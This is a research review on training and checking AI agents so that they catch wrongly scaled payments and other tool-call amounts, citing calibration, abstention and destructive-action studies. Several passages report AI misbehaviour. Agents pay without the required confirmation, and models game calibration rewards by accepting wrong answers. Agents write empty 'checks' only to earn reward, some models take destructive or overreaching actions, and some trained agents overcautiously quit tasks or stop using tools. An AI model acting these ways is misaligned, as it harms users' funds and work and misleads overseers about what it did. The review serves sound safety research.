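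Which reading an agent checks also matters. Lobstar Wilde checked its balance just before the transfer, so a prompt that said only "check your balance before sending" would have changed nothing. The agent also needed its balance from before the purchase.

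## Does an agent's confidence warn of a wrongly scaled action?

Checking only the amounts an agent doubts would save time, but it works only if the agent is usually less confident when the amount is wrong. The evidence is indirect, because researchers have measured agents' confidence in answers, tool calls and whole tasks, but not in the size of an action.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from perfect calibration. To compute it, researchers group the model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for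 a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose three agents each make 100 payments and get 88 right.

| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for 80 payments (76 right), 60% for 20 (12 right) | 0 | 0.086 | 0.77 |
| B | 88% for every payment | 0 | 0.106 | 0.5 |
| C | 100% for every payment | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right payment has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Agent B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help decide which payments to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative.

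Agent A does best on every measure but still makes four wrong payments at 95% confidence. If those four are the scale errors, checking only payments below 90% confidence will miss them all. The measures also don't account for the size of a mistake, so a payment off by a cent counts the same as one off by a factor of a thousand.

### Why a decimals slip may leave no doubt

An agent that is wrong about a token's decimals has no reason to be unsure, because its arithmetic is right. If the failure is silent, the tool's output won't give it a reason either.

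Another way to estimate confidence is to have the model write the same call several times and see how often the versions agree. *T-Lens* (2026), which describes a method for withholding tool calls, treats two calls as the same if their function and arguments match. Comparing repeated calls would probably expose an occasional extra zero, because the model is unlikely to add it every time. But a model with a false belief about the decimals could write the same wrong amount on every attempt, which would produce a high confidence estimate.

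A false belief can also cause many errors at once. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments and is 99% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the payments are right is 37%. If every payment depends on the same belief about one token's decimals, there is a 99% chance that all are right and a 1% chance that all are wrong. The agent's confidence in each payment is well calibrated in both cases. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration for the whole task.

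*MICE for CATs* (2025) trains a small estimator on a model's internal signals to judge whether a tool call is correct before it runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) compares several such methods. This is the closest work to measuring a model's confidence in an amount. But an estimator can only detect uncertainty that is present in the model, so it may miss confident errors.

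### Search makes agents more confident when they are wrong

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools make a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, more or less overconfident. The model answered factual questions with a search tool and maths problems with a tool that runs code. The table shows its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
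|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues think this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, which the agent takes as support for its answer. If they are right, payment tools may be more like search, because a payment of the wrong size that goes through still returns a success message.

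Even with code, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was almost 90%, so a rule that flags low confidence would have caught few of them.

### Training an agent to report its confidence honestly

Xuan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve the calibration of three small search agents. Each agent stated a confidence q between 0 and 1 with its answer. One of the rewards they tried comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025):

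reward = correct − λ(q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much calibration matters. When λ is 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a right answer with zero confidence. An agent that struggles to find right answers can therefore settle for wrong ones and report zero confidence in them.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model rewarded only for a good Brier score became almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.006, but its accuracy fell from 11% to 0.1%.

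To prevent this, Xuan and colleagues designed a reward that always pays more for a right answer than for a wrong one:

- **Right answer:** 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), which is at least 1.
- **Wrong answer:** −β₂q², which is at most 0.

If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the agent still earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions held out of training.

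| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for calibration | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.70 |
| Brier term, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.98 |
| Brier term, λ = 1/3 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.74 |
| Right answers always earn more | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.76 |

The new reward cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by about two thirds without reducing accuracy. The two larger models also became better calibrated, and their accuracy stayed about the same.

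The agents had trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but with live web search they were still better calibrated than agents trained without the new reward, and their accuracy was within a percentage point of those agents' accuracy. The researchers also applied the reward to an agent that solves maths problems with code. Its ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but was still 0.57, down from 0.69, on the much harder AIME 2024. This agent was trained separately, so the result doesn't show that calibration learned on search carries over to maths, let alone to payments. The models were also small (3 to 7 billion parameters), and the questions had short answers that are easy to mark.

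### Predicting whether the whole task will succeed

An agent can also estimate its chance of finishing the whole task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but it succeeded on only 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% and succeeded on 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%.

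Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence. For GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount whether the work was right or wrong, so the prompt made the model no better at spotting failures. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed work, though with 100 tasks this could be chance. Asking an agent "what is wrong with this amount?" might work better than asking "is this amount right?", but probably not for every model.

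Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to make these forecasts. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation. Training worked as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times.
2. At every step, it states its confidence that the current attempt will eventually succeed.
3. When the attempt ends, each of these forecasts earns 1 − (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
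4. Training reinforces steps from successful attempts and steps with accurate forecasts.

Hathidara tried four variants of the reward. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about a fifth of the tasks.

Much of this improvement came from the agents learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were hardly any better, at 0.044 to 0.054. The evidence that the agents also got better at telling which attempts would succeed comes from the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps where the agents were most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and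 66%.

The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It didn't get measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This is a serious limitation for catching scale errors, because an agent normally gets an easy task like paying 25 tokens right. A forecast of success based on the task's difficulty would be high even on the one attempt where the agent added three zeros.

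Results in other settings were mixed. When Hathidara repeated the training in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent got better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but this advantage disappeared over the full game. A 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly in ALFWorld. The results for live online shopping were inconclusive because the agents rarely succeeded. The agent trained separately in each setting, so these results are evidence that the method transfers, not that the learned skill does.

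### Letting an agent quit

An agent can also act on its doubts without putting a number on them. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) used prompts, with no training, to give 12 models the option to quit in 144 risky scenarios from ToolEmu, the simulated tool environment that Tang and colleagues also used. One prompt only mentioned that the agent could quit. A stricter prompt required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, unless it could take a safe action or safely find out more.

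Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The stricter prompt raised safety by 0.39 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The milder prompt raised safety by only 0.17, so most agents needed to be told when to quit, not just that they could. The table shows the effect of the stricter prompt on four of the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Share of tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
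| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

The small loss of helpfulness is misleading because the scoring rules give 2 points out of 3 to an agent that quits a risky, ambiguous task and asks for clarification. Claude 4 Sonnet could therefore quit almost three quarters of the tasks and keep its score, even though it left those tasks undone. All the scenarios also had incomplete instructions, so we can't tell from the study how often these agents would quit ordinary tasks for no good reason.

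Quitting works best when the agent can detect the problem. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the stricter prompt, the agent stops and asks which one to use. Lobstar Wilde detected no ambiguity like this when it gave away its tokens, so permission to quit probably wouldn't have helped.

As a less drastic alternative, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a separate controller to choose whether an agent should ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. For training data, they copied the simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each available option to see how it turned out. The controller modestly improved the performance of three small agents. But it counts an irreversible action as a critical error only if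 the agent lacked the required authorisation, so an authorised payment of the wrong size wouldn't count.

### Stating a range for the amount

A scale check needs an expected size to compare with the action. If an agent estimates that a payment should be between 20 and 30 dollars, the check can catch a payment of 25,000 dollars even when the agent is certain the payment is right. A confidence statement such as "I am 95% sure this payment is right" doesn't help because it gives no expected amount.

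The agent should state the range before it works out the argument, or it may choose a range to fit a mistaken value. Kaddour and colleagues offer weak support for this order. Their models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before seeing a solution than after, possibly because seeing a plausible solution raised their confidence, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

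Writing down an expected range might have stopped Lobstar Wilde. If it had looked up the price before buying and written that it expected 37,000 to 65,000 tokens, the amount it was about to send would have been about 800 times the upper limit. A range ten times wider in each direction would still have caught this error, but it would not catch a tenfold one.

To test an agent's ranges, researchers can ask for 90% ranges on many questions and count how many contain the true value. They also need to penalise width, because a range from zero to infinity is always right. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) does this with a score that, like the scale gap, is based on logarithms. For a 90% range, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the range misses the true value, so lower scores are better. The table uses base-10 logarithms and a true amount of 25 dollars.

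| Stated range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 dollars | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 to 10,000 dollars | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 200 to 300 dollars | 0.18 | 0.90 | 18.2 |

Models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for rough estimates in powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about population statistics, such as how many Americans have smoked. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models to forecast quantities in the news and gave them a tool to search earlier articles.

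| Study | Range requested | Ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9–44%, depending on the model and its reasoning effort |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 62–79%, depending on the model |

These results may be less bad for scale checks than they look. If a model answers "20 to 25%" and the truth is 27%, the range is wrong but the scale is fine. Epstein and colleagues' test is more relevant because a miss there usually means an error of about a factor of ten or more. However, its questions are much harder than estimating a normal payment, and it tested small models that are now old.

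Asking a model for more certainty doesn't reliably produce wider ranges. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time when Epstein and colleagues asked for 90%, and 64% when they asked for 99%. Hobor and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't consistently help either. Qin and Andriushchenko found that ranges were least reliable for very large quantities, which is a reason to ask for a range in dollars or tokens rather than raw units.

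A statistical correction called conformal prediction works better. In Epstein and colleagues' version, a program measures how far the true values fall outside the model's ranges on practice questions. It then widens every new range enough to have covered the desired share of the practice answers. This brought the share of answers covered close to the target, and a similar method did so for most of Hobor and colleagues' models. The coverage guarantee depends on new cases resembling the practice ones, so a correction based on routine supplier payments might fail for a newly created token. The correction can also make the ranges too wide to catch a tenfold error.

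None of these studies had an agent state a range and then compare it with a tool call's argument, and no published work seems to have tested this. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their score as a reward in reinforcement learning. That could teach a model to give ranges that better reflect its uncertainty, but the agent would still need to compare the amount in its tool call with the range before acting.

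## Can agents be trained to check the scale of their actions?

No published study seems to have trained an agent specifically on scale errors, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mainly from experiments that trained agents to wait for evidence, ask before irreversible actions or predict whether a tool call will succeed. Agents in these experiments learned to gather more evidence before committing, even on unfamiliar tasks. Teaching them to ask the user first has been less successful.

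### What would the training data look like?

A study of scale errors would need episodes where the amount in the tool call differs from the intended amount by a known factor. It would also need episodes where an unusual amount is correct. Otherwise, the agent could learn to stop at every large number without comparing it with anything. In the examples below, earlier payments to the supplier were all between 20 and 30 tokens.

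| User's request | Amount in the drafted call | Scale gap from the request | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 25,000 tokens | 3 | Correct it to 25 |
| 25,000 tokens for a new machine | 25,000 tokens | 0 | Pay |
| 25,000 tokens for a new machine | 25 tokens | 3 | Correct it to 25,000 |
| 2,500 tokens, with no reason given | 2,500 tokens | 0 | Ask the user |
| 25 tokens | 25,000,000 raw units, token has 6 decimals | 0 | Pay |
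| 25 tokens | 25,000,000 raw units, token has 18 decimals | 12 | Correct it to 25 × 10¹⁸ |

Several of these calls are identical but need different responses. The agent can tell them apart only by rereading the request or looking up the token's decimals, which are the habits we want it to learn.

Researchers have already planted errors like these for other purposes. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a prompt that makes a model insert exactly one wrong dose or wrong timing into a correct medical answer, to test whether graders notice. For training on scale, a program would be better than a prompted model, since it could multiply the amount by a chosen factor and record that factor. *ToolCritic* (2025) used synthetic data to train a separate model to recognise eight kinds of tool-use error. One is misinterpreting a tool's output, which is roughly what Lobstar Wilde did when it read its balance.

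Many of the planted errors should be off by a power of ten. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), the model Mistral Small 4 got 301 of 1,000 unit-conversion questions wrong, even after the scoring allowed for differences in format. Of the wrong answers, 96 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. This is direct evidence of scale errors, but only from one model answering questions.

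An agent trained only on errors that are off by a power of ten might learn just to look for extra zeros. It could then miss an error such as using 100 ETH when the user meant 100 dollars, where the factor depends on the price of ETH. The training data should also include errors by other factors, such as 12.5 or 3,000.

Unit errors probably deserve extra weight, because models seem less likely to notice them. In an experiment in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), models had to continue from reasoning that contained a planted mistake. They often checked or backtracked after arithmetic mistakes, but frequently carried unit errors through to the answer. The comparison is imperfect because many of the questions didn't specify the unit for the answer.

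Planted errors also differ from an agent's own errors, which follow from something it believes. To collect the agent's own errors, researchers could run it on thousands of simulated payments and keep those it got wrong by a factor of ten or more. Good models may make too few of these errors on ordinary tasks. Researchers could induce more by leaving a unit out of a tool's description in the simulator, or by deleting the agent's notes halfway through a task, as happened to Lobstar Wilde.

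### Corrected examples and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning on corrected episodes would teach the agent how to check an amount. Each example would show the agent stating the expected amount, looking up the decimals, comparing the two quantities and deciding whether to pay. The developer should train the model only on the check and the corrected call, because training it to imitate the mistaken draft as well would reinforce the error.

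*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) takes a similar approach to tool errors in general. The researchers collected common failures, introduced them into correct tool calls, and added a reflection on the mistake followed by the right call. They then trained the model mostly with reinforcement learning. However, an agent that learns to reflect after a failed call may not learn to catch a wrong amount before making a call that will run without an error.

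Reinforcement learning could teach an agent which mistakes it tends to make and how much effort a check is worth, because the agent would make its own payments in a simulator and receive a reward that depends on what happened. Fine-tuning on examples wouldn't teach it these things.

Rewarding an agent only for correct payments probably wouldn't be enough to teach it to check. An agent that gets 999 out of 1,000 payments right without checking still earns the full reward 999 times, so the reward also has to penalize the rare error heavily.

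### How much should an error cost?

Suppose an executed error costs 1,000 and a needless pause costs 1. A pause here means asking the user, and for simplicity it always catches the error and costs nothing when there is one. If the chance of an error is p, the expected costs are:

- **Pay without asking:** 1,000p
- **Pause:** 1 − p

Pausing is better when p is greater than 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If users caught only half of the errors they were asked about, pausing would prevent less harm, so the threshold would rise to about 0.2%.

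The table shows what happens with other costs.

| Cost of an executed error | Cost of a needless pause | Pause when the chance of error exceeds | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | Asks about doubtful payments |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% | Asks about nearly every payment |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | Always asks |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Asks only if an error is more likely than not |
| 1 | 100 | 99% | Almost never asks |
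| 0 | 1 | No chance is high enough | Never asks |

Even with sensible penalties, the agent has to distinguish a 0.05% chance of error from a 0.5% chance. The confidence training that Xuan and colleagues tried fell far short of this precision.

A check with a lower cost would help. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the chance that a tool call is wrong by the harm it would do, then chooses among acting, verifying, testing in a sandbox, asking for clarification, seeking approval and declining, each with its own cost. If looking up a token's decimals costs 0.01 in the example above and reliably catches the error, the lookup is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.001%. The agent should then look up the decimals before almost every payment and ask the user only if doubt remains.

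The penalty should also depend on the amount at stake, since a fixed penalty of 1,000 would be the same for a loss of 3 dollars as for a loss of 400,000. A simulator records how much money moved, so the penalty can be calculated from that amount, even though an agent may misjudge the stakes in real use.

Another problem is that training data will contain far more errors than ordinary work does. Suppose half of the training episodes contain an error, compared with one payment in 1,000 in real use. A payment with features 100 times more common in correct payments than in errors would then have about a 1% chance of being wrong in training, but only 0.001% in real use. If a wrong payment is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, an agent would learn to pause on such payments in training and would then interrupt people constantly in real use.

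The developer could fix this by adding many more correct payments or by reducing the penalty during training. With errors in half of the episodes, a penalty of about 1 produces the same decisions as a penalty of 1,000 when errors occur in one in 1,000. The penalty can be this much smaller because the agent encounters errors about 500 times as often and correct payments about half as often.

### Learning to wait for evidence

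The most promising experiment is in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It aimed to stop a form of the knowing-doing gap in which agents answer while they still have several possible answers in mind.

In one of their tasks, an agent has to find a red cylinder under one of four cups. It has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. An ordinary reward pays for a lucky guess as much as for an answer the agent has checked. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), works differently:

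1. The agent writes which answers it thinks are still possible, then either gathers more evidence or answers.
2. The simulator calculates the exact probability of each answer from the evidence so far.
3. A teacher program uses these probabilities to look ahead and decide how worthwhile each action is.
4. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take the same action.
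5. The agent tries several actions from the same position, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

Lifting another cup earns about 0. Answering "cup 4" earns −7.42 even if the cylinder is there, because the teacher would give that answer only about 0.06% of the time. Once the evidence is sufficient, an extra step reduces the reward very little. The reward is therefore lopsided, much like the 1,000-to-1 costs for payments.

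Sin and colleagues trained three small vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on seven games. They tested the models on new versions of those games (HiddenGames) and on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent explores a picture through a small window, and in RoboQuest it does tasks in simulated kitchens. The accuracy figures are averages over the three models.

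| Benchmark | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, rewarded for right answers (GRPO) | Accuracy, RLVB | Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, untrained → RLVB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 24.7% | 26.8% | 38.6% | 8% → 51% |
| Pro-Worlds | 17.4% | 15.1% | 30.2% | 0.4% → 12% |
| RoboQuest | 34.7% | 32.0% | 59.3% | 36% → 74% |

The training narrowed the gap between belief and action. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the models had just written that several answers were possible, they still answered 3–68% of the time before training, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, they did so 0.1–2.2% of the time.

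A token payment would suit this method well. The simulator could pick the token's number of decimals at random and let the agent query it. It would heavily penalize any payment made before the query, even if the agent guessed the decimals correctly. This would also work on confident mistakes, because the penalty depends on what the agent has looked up, not on how sure it is.

The simulator has to include every possibility and its probability, which is feasible for decimals or a lost balance. That is harder for typing errors, because nobody knows exactly how often users type 2,500 when they mean 25. The standard of evidence would also have to be stricter. Sin and colleagues counted evidence as sufficient once the most likely answer had a 95% chance of being right, but a 5% chance of error is about fifty times too high under the 1,000-to-1 costs.

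The trained agents also didn't get better at interpreting what they saw. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before. Even with sufficient evidence, 8–34% of answers were wrong across the methods tested. Reading "6" from a token's program is much easier than remembering what was in a picture, so a payment agent should do better. But an agent that learns to look up its balance could still misunderstand what the balance includes.

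### Learning which actions can't be undone

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, taught small models to treat tools differently according to their effects. In their simulated office, EffectWorld, each tool is labeled by whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a change that the agent can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email or spending money. The agent has to propose an irreversible action and wait for the user to confirm it.

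The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 5,976 correct runs of office tasks and about 15,000 public examples of tool use. Its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of office task, and from 52% to 82% on a harder set that included new kinds.

They then tested the agent in an online shop with tools it had never seen. The instructions to confirm irreversible actions were the same, but the agent followed them less often than it had before training. The table shows results for several versions of the agent on 547 shop tasks.

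| Version | Tasks completed | Payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74% | 7 |
| Fine-tuned on correct runs | 83% | 24 |
| Also given effect labels, with some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |
| Also shown when to decline because a tool is missing | 78% | 42 |
| Also shown when to decline because no tool quite fits | 74% | 64 |
| Further trained on pairs of good and bad actions (DPO) | 67% | 5 |

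When asked to buy an item, every fine-tuned version that Kovalenko and Redchych examined in detail paid without confirming at least about half the time. If the user then complained about the wording of the reply, the agent could pay again. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to confirm before using particular office tools, not before irreversible actions in general. Adding the effect labels and renaming some tools helped only slightly, perhaps because they renamed the tools in only a third of the office examples.

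The agents also didn't learn to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. In some of the harder office tasks, two contacts had the same first name and the agent needed to ask which one the user meant. The untrained model and all nine trained versions scored 0% on these tasks. One version invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 tasks.

On a separate test, fine-tuning raised the agent's score on conversations in which a required value was missing from 15.5% to 22.5%, so the agent had not stopped asking altogether. It seems to have learned to ask when a value was missing, but not when a value had two possible meanings. The request "send 100", which could mean dollars or ETH, is more like the case of the two contacts. Training for scale checks should therefore include examples of this kind of ambiguity.

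The pairs of good and bad actions are also relevant because some of the bad actions contained a wrong argument value. Kovalenko and Redchych tried three ways of training on the pairs, and none did better than further fine-tuning on correct runs. DPO, which trains the model to prefer the good action in each pair, made the agent more careful in the shop, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Showing the agent a wrong amount may therefore teach it little unless it also sees many examples of the right response.

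EffectWorld labels a payment as irreversible, but a payment of 25,000 tokens gets the same label as one of 25. The labels would need to account for quantity before they could help train agents to check scale. The simulated user would also have to read the amount and reject a wrong one. Currently, it approves every proposal it recognises, even one involving the wrong person or item.

### Predicting what an action will do

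An agent could also learn to predict the result of an action before taking it. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write tool calls and to predict what the system would return. They took examples of calls and results from logs of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models write correct tool calls.

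After fine-tuning, the model correctly predicted 94% of the time whether a call would pass the test. Adding the prediction task also made it better at writing calls. It got 80.2% of calls right with reinforcement learning but no prediction task, and 86.7% with the task in both stages of training.

The researchers then used the predictions as a check. The model wrote several versions of a call, predicted the result of each, and used the one it thought most likely to pass. With 64 versions, this raised the success rate from 84.3% to 88.4%. They also let the model refuse when none of the versions looked good enough. With one version per request, it refused 24% of requests, and about 94.5% of the calls it made were correct.

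These figures imply that wrong calls fell from about 16% of requests to 4%, and that roughly half of the calls the model refused would have been correct. That is a good tradeoff when one call in six is wrong. But if only one payment in 1,000 were wrong and the model refused correct payments at the same rate, it would refuse more than 140 correct payments for every error it stopped.

The predictions were about passing or failing, not about quantities. In the benchmark, a wrong amount can count as a failure because the test includes the right answer. A real payment system doesn't have that answer, so its logs would record a payment of 25,000 tokens as successful even if the user wanted to send 25. A model trained on those logs could learn to approve scale errors.

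Predicting the balance would be more useful. If a wallet holds 100,000 tokens and the user wants to send 25, the agent should expect 99,975 to remain. A prediction of 75,000 would expose a scaling error before any money moved. The logs contain real balances, so a model could learn from them how raw units affect a wallet. For a new token, the model would still need to look up its number of decimals, or its prediction would contain the same error.

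### How OpenAI trains against destructive actions

Developers have started to train their commercial models to address related problems. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version lists incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error, where the model understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out. The spec recommends controlling side effects, avoiding errors of fact and reasoning, and expressing uncertainty.

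OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. These aims can conflict when the missing detail is a unit, as in "send 100".

The clearest account of such training is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI's coding models were more likely to destroy data when they came across changes the user had made during a task. To address this, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for not undoing them. It also changed the prompt in its command-line tool so that the model would ask about such conflicts.

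This training seems to have helped later models. *GPT-5.5* (bayesiansapien, 2026), a set of notes on that model's system card, reports that the model's score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.86 to 0.90, and its score for undoing its own changes without damaging the user's work rose from 0.18 to 0.52. The notes don't separate the effect of the training from other improvements in the model.

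Progress in avoiding one kind of destructive action doesn't guarantee more caution in general. thezvi's *GPT 5.5* describes the same model as more likely to take aggressive actions as an agent. OpenAI's system card reports that in coding tests its successor, GPT-5.6, went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 to take potentially destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions, but gives no figure for these. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6.

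None of these results measures scale errors. An agent that has permission to pay a supplier but adds three zeros to the amount hasn't made an unauthorised transaction in the usual sense or deleted anything. But OpenAI's method could easily be extended to amounts. During a task, a simulated exchange could change a token's price, or a simulated colleague could spend part of the balance, and the agent would earn its reward only if it noticed the change before paying.

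### Would the habit spread to new tools?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether this training carries over to new situations. RLVB improved all three models on both benchmarks that weren't in its training. But what models learned about confirmation from EffectWorld mostly didn't transfer outside the office setting, and Pan and colleagues' model, fine-tuned on common blockchain transactions, stayed weak on some of the rarer ones.

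The type of training may explain part of the difference. RLVB penalised agents for their own premature answers, whereas the other two studies mostly had models imitate correct examples. RLVB's seven games were also more varied than EffectWorld's nine kinds of office task. However, in all of RLVB's tests, the agent explores and then gives one final answer. An agent that pays forty invoices has to decide forty times whether it knows enough to act, usually without anything in the task to suggest that it should explore.

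It therefore seems sensible to train on payments, doses and measurements together, with different tool names and units in each episode. Kovalenko and Redchych similarly suggest renaming every tool in every example or adding another kind of work. They tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might generalise better from the same data.

Even if the habit carries over to new settings, it may turn into a reluctance to use tools at all. When Kovalenko and Redchych taught another small model, Falcon3-3B, to decline requests for which it lacked a tool, its average number of tool calls per task in the shop fell from 6.2 to 0.01, and its success rate halved to 17%. It still scored 98% on familiar office tasks, so developers might not notice the problem until they tried the agent somewhere new.

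### Would the agent really check, or only write that it had?

An agent can earn a reward for checking without checking anything. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes this risk in programming, where a judge rewards an agent for repeatedly fixing and retesting its code. The agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test several times. A payment agent could similarly write "expected 25, sending 25, gap of 0" before every transfer, whatever amount the call contained.

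The researchers address this with programs that detect empty behaviour, such as repeated commands, and take away a point for it. These programs never award points, so the agent can't collect rewards by passing their checks. For payments, a program could penalise the agent if the amount in its written check differed from the amount in the call, or if it claimed to have looked up decimals without making the query.

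Sin and colleagues' results are another reason not to reward the written check itself. Before training, one model that stated its beliefs had an accuracy of about 25% on HiddenGames and 34% on RoboQuest. Rewarding it only for stating accurate beliefs left its HiddenGames accuracy about the same and lowered its RoboQuest accuracy to 20%. Rewarding its actions instead raised accuracy to 36% and 61%, and the model learned to act on its stated beliefs even though the reward didn't depend on them.

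Some developers may also directly reward agents for asking. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for getting the user's confirmation before using a sensitive tool when the request is ambiguous. This is reasonable, but if every payment counted as sensitive and ambiguous, the agent would ask every time, and users might stop reading the amounts they approve.

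Rewards for brevity, however, could discourage scale checks. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge reads the agent's whole run and can penalise unsafe tool calls, but the agent also loses points for any turn longer than 400 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A turn of 800 tokens loses a full point, while the judge's score runs only from 0 to 3. A scale check needs only a few lines, but an agent that has already reasoned at length about an invoice might learn to skip it to avoid losing more points.

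## Which checks are better done outside the agent?

Some scale checks can be done outside the agent. Payment software can refuse amounts that are too large or have no unit, a program can compare a value with the usual range, and a second model can review each tool call. Hospitals and trading firms have used limits for years, so there is direct evidence of how well they stop scale errors, although people rather than agents made those errors. The evidence for the other designs is mostly indirect.

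| Design | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the amount | Anything above the limit, whatever the agent believes | Errors below the limit | Blocks rare large payments, and someone has to keep the limit up to date |
| Required unit | Amounts whose unit the tool would have to guess | A wrong unit that the agent states confidently | Developers have to change their tools |
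| Plausible range | Values far outside the usual range | Errors within the range | False alarms about unusual but correct values |
| Second model as reviewer | Mismatches with the user's request | Mistakes that both models make | Extra model calls and some blocked work |

### Limits that block and limits that warn

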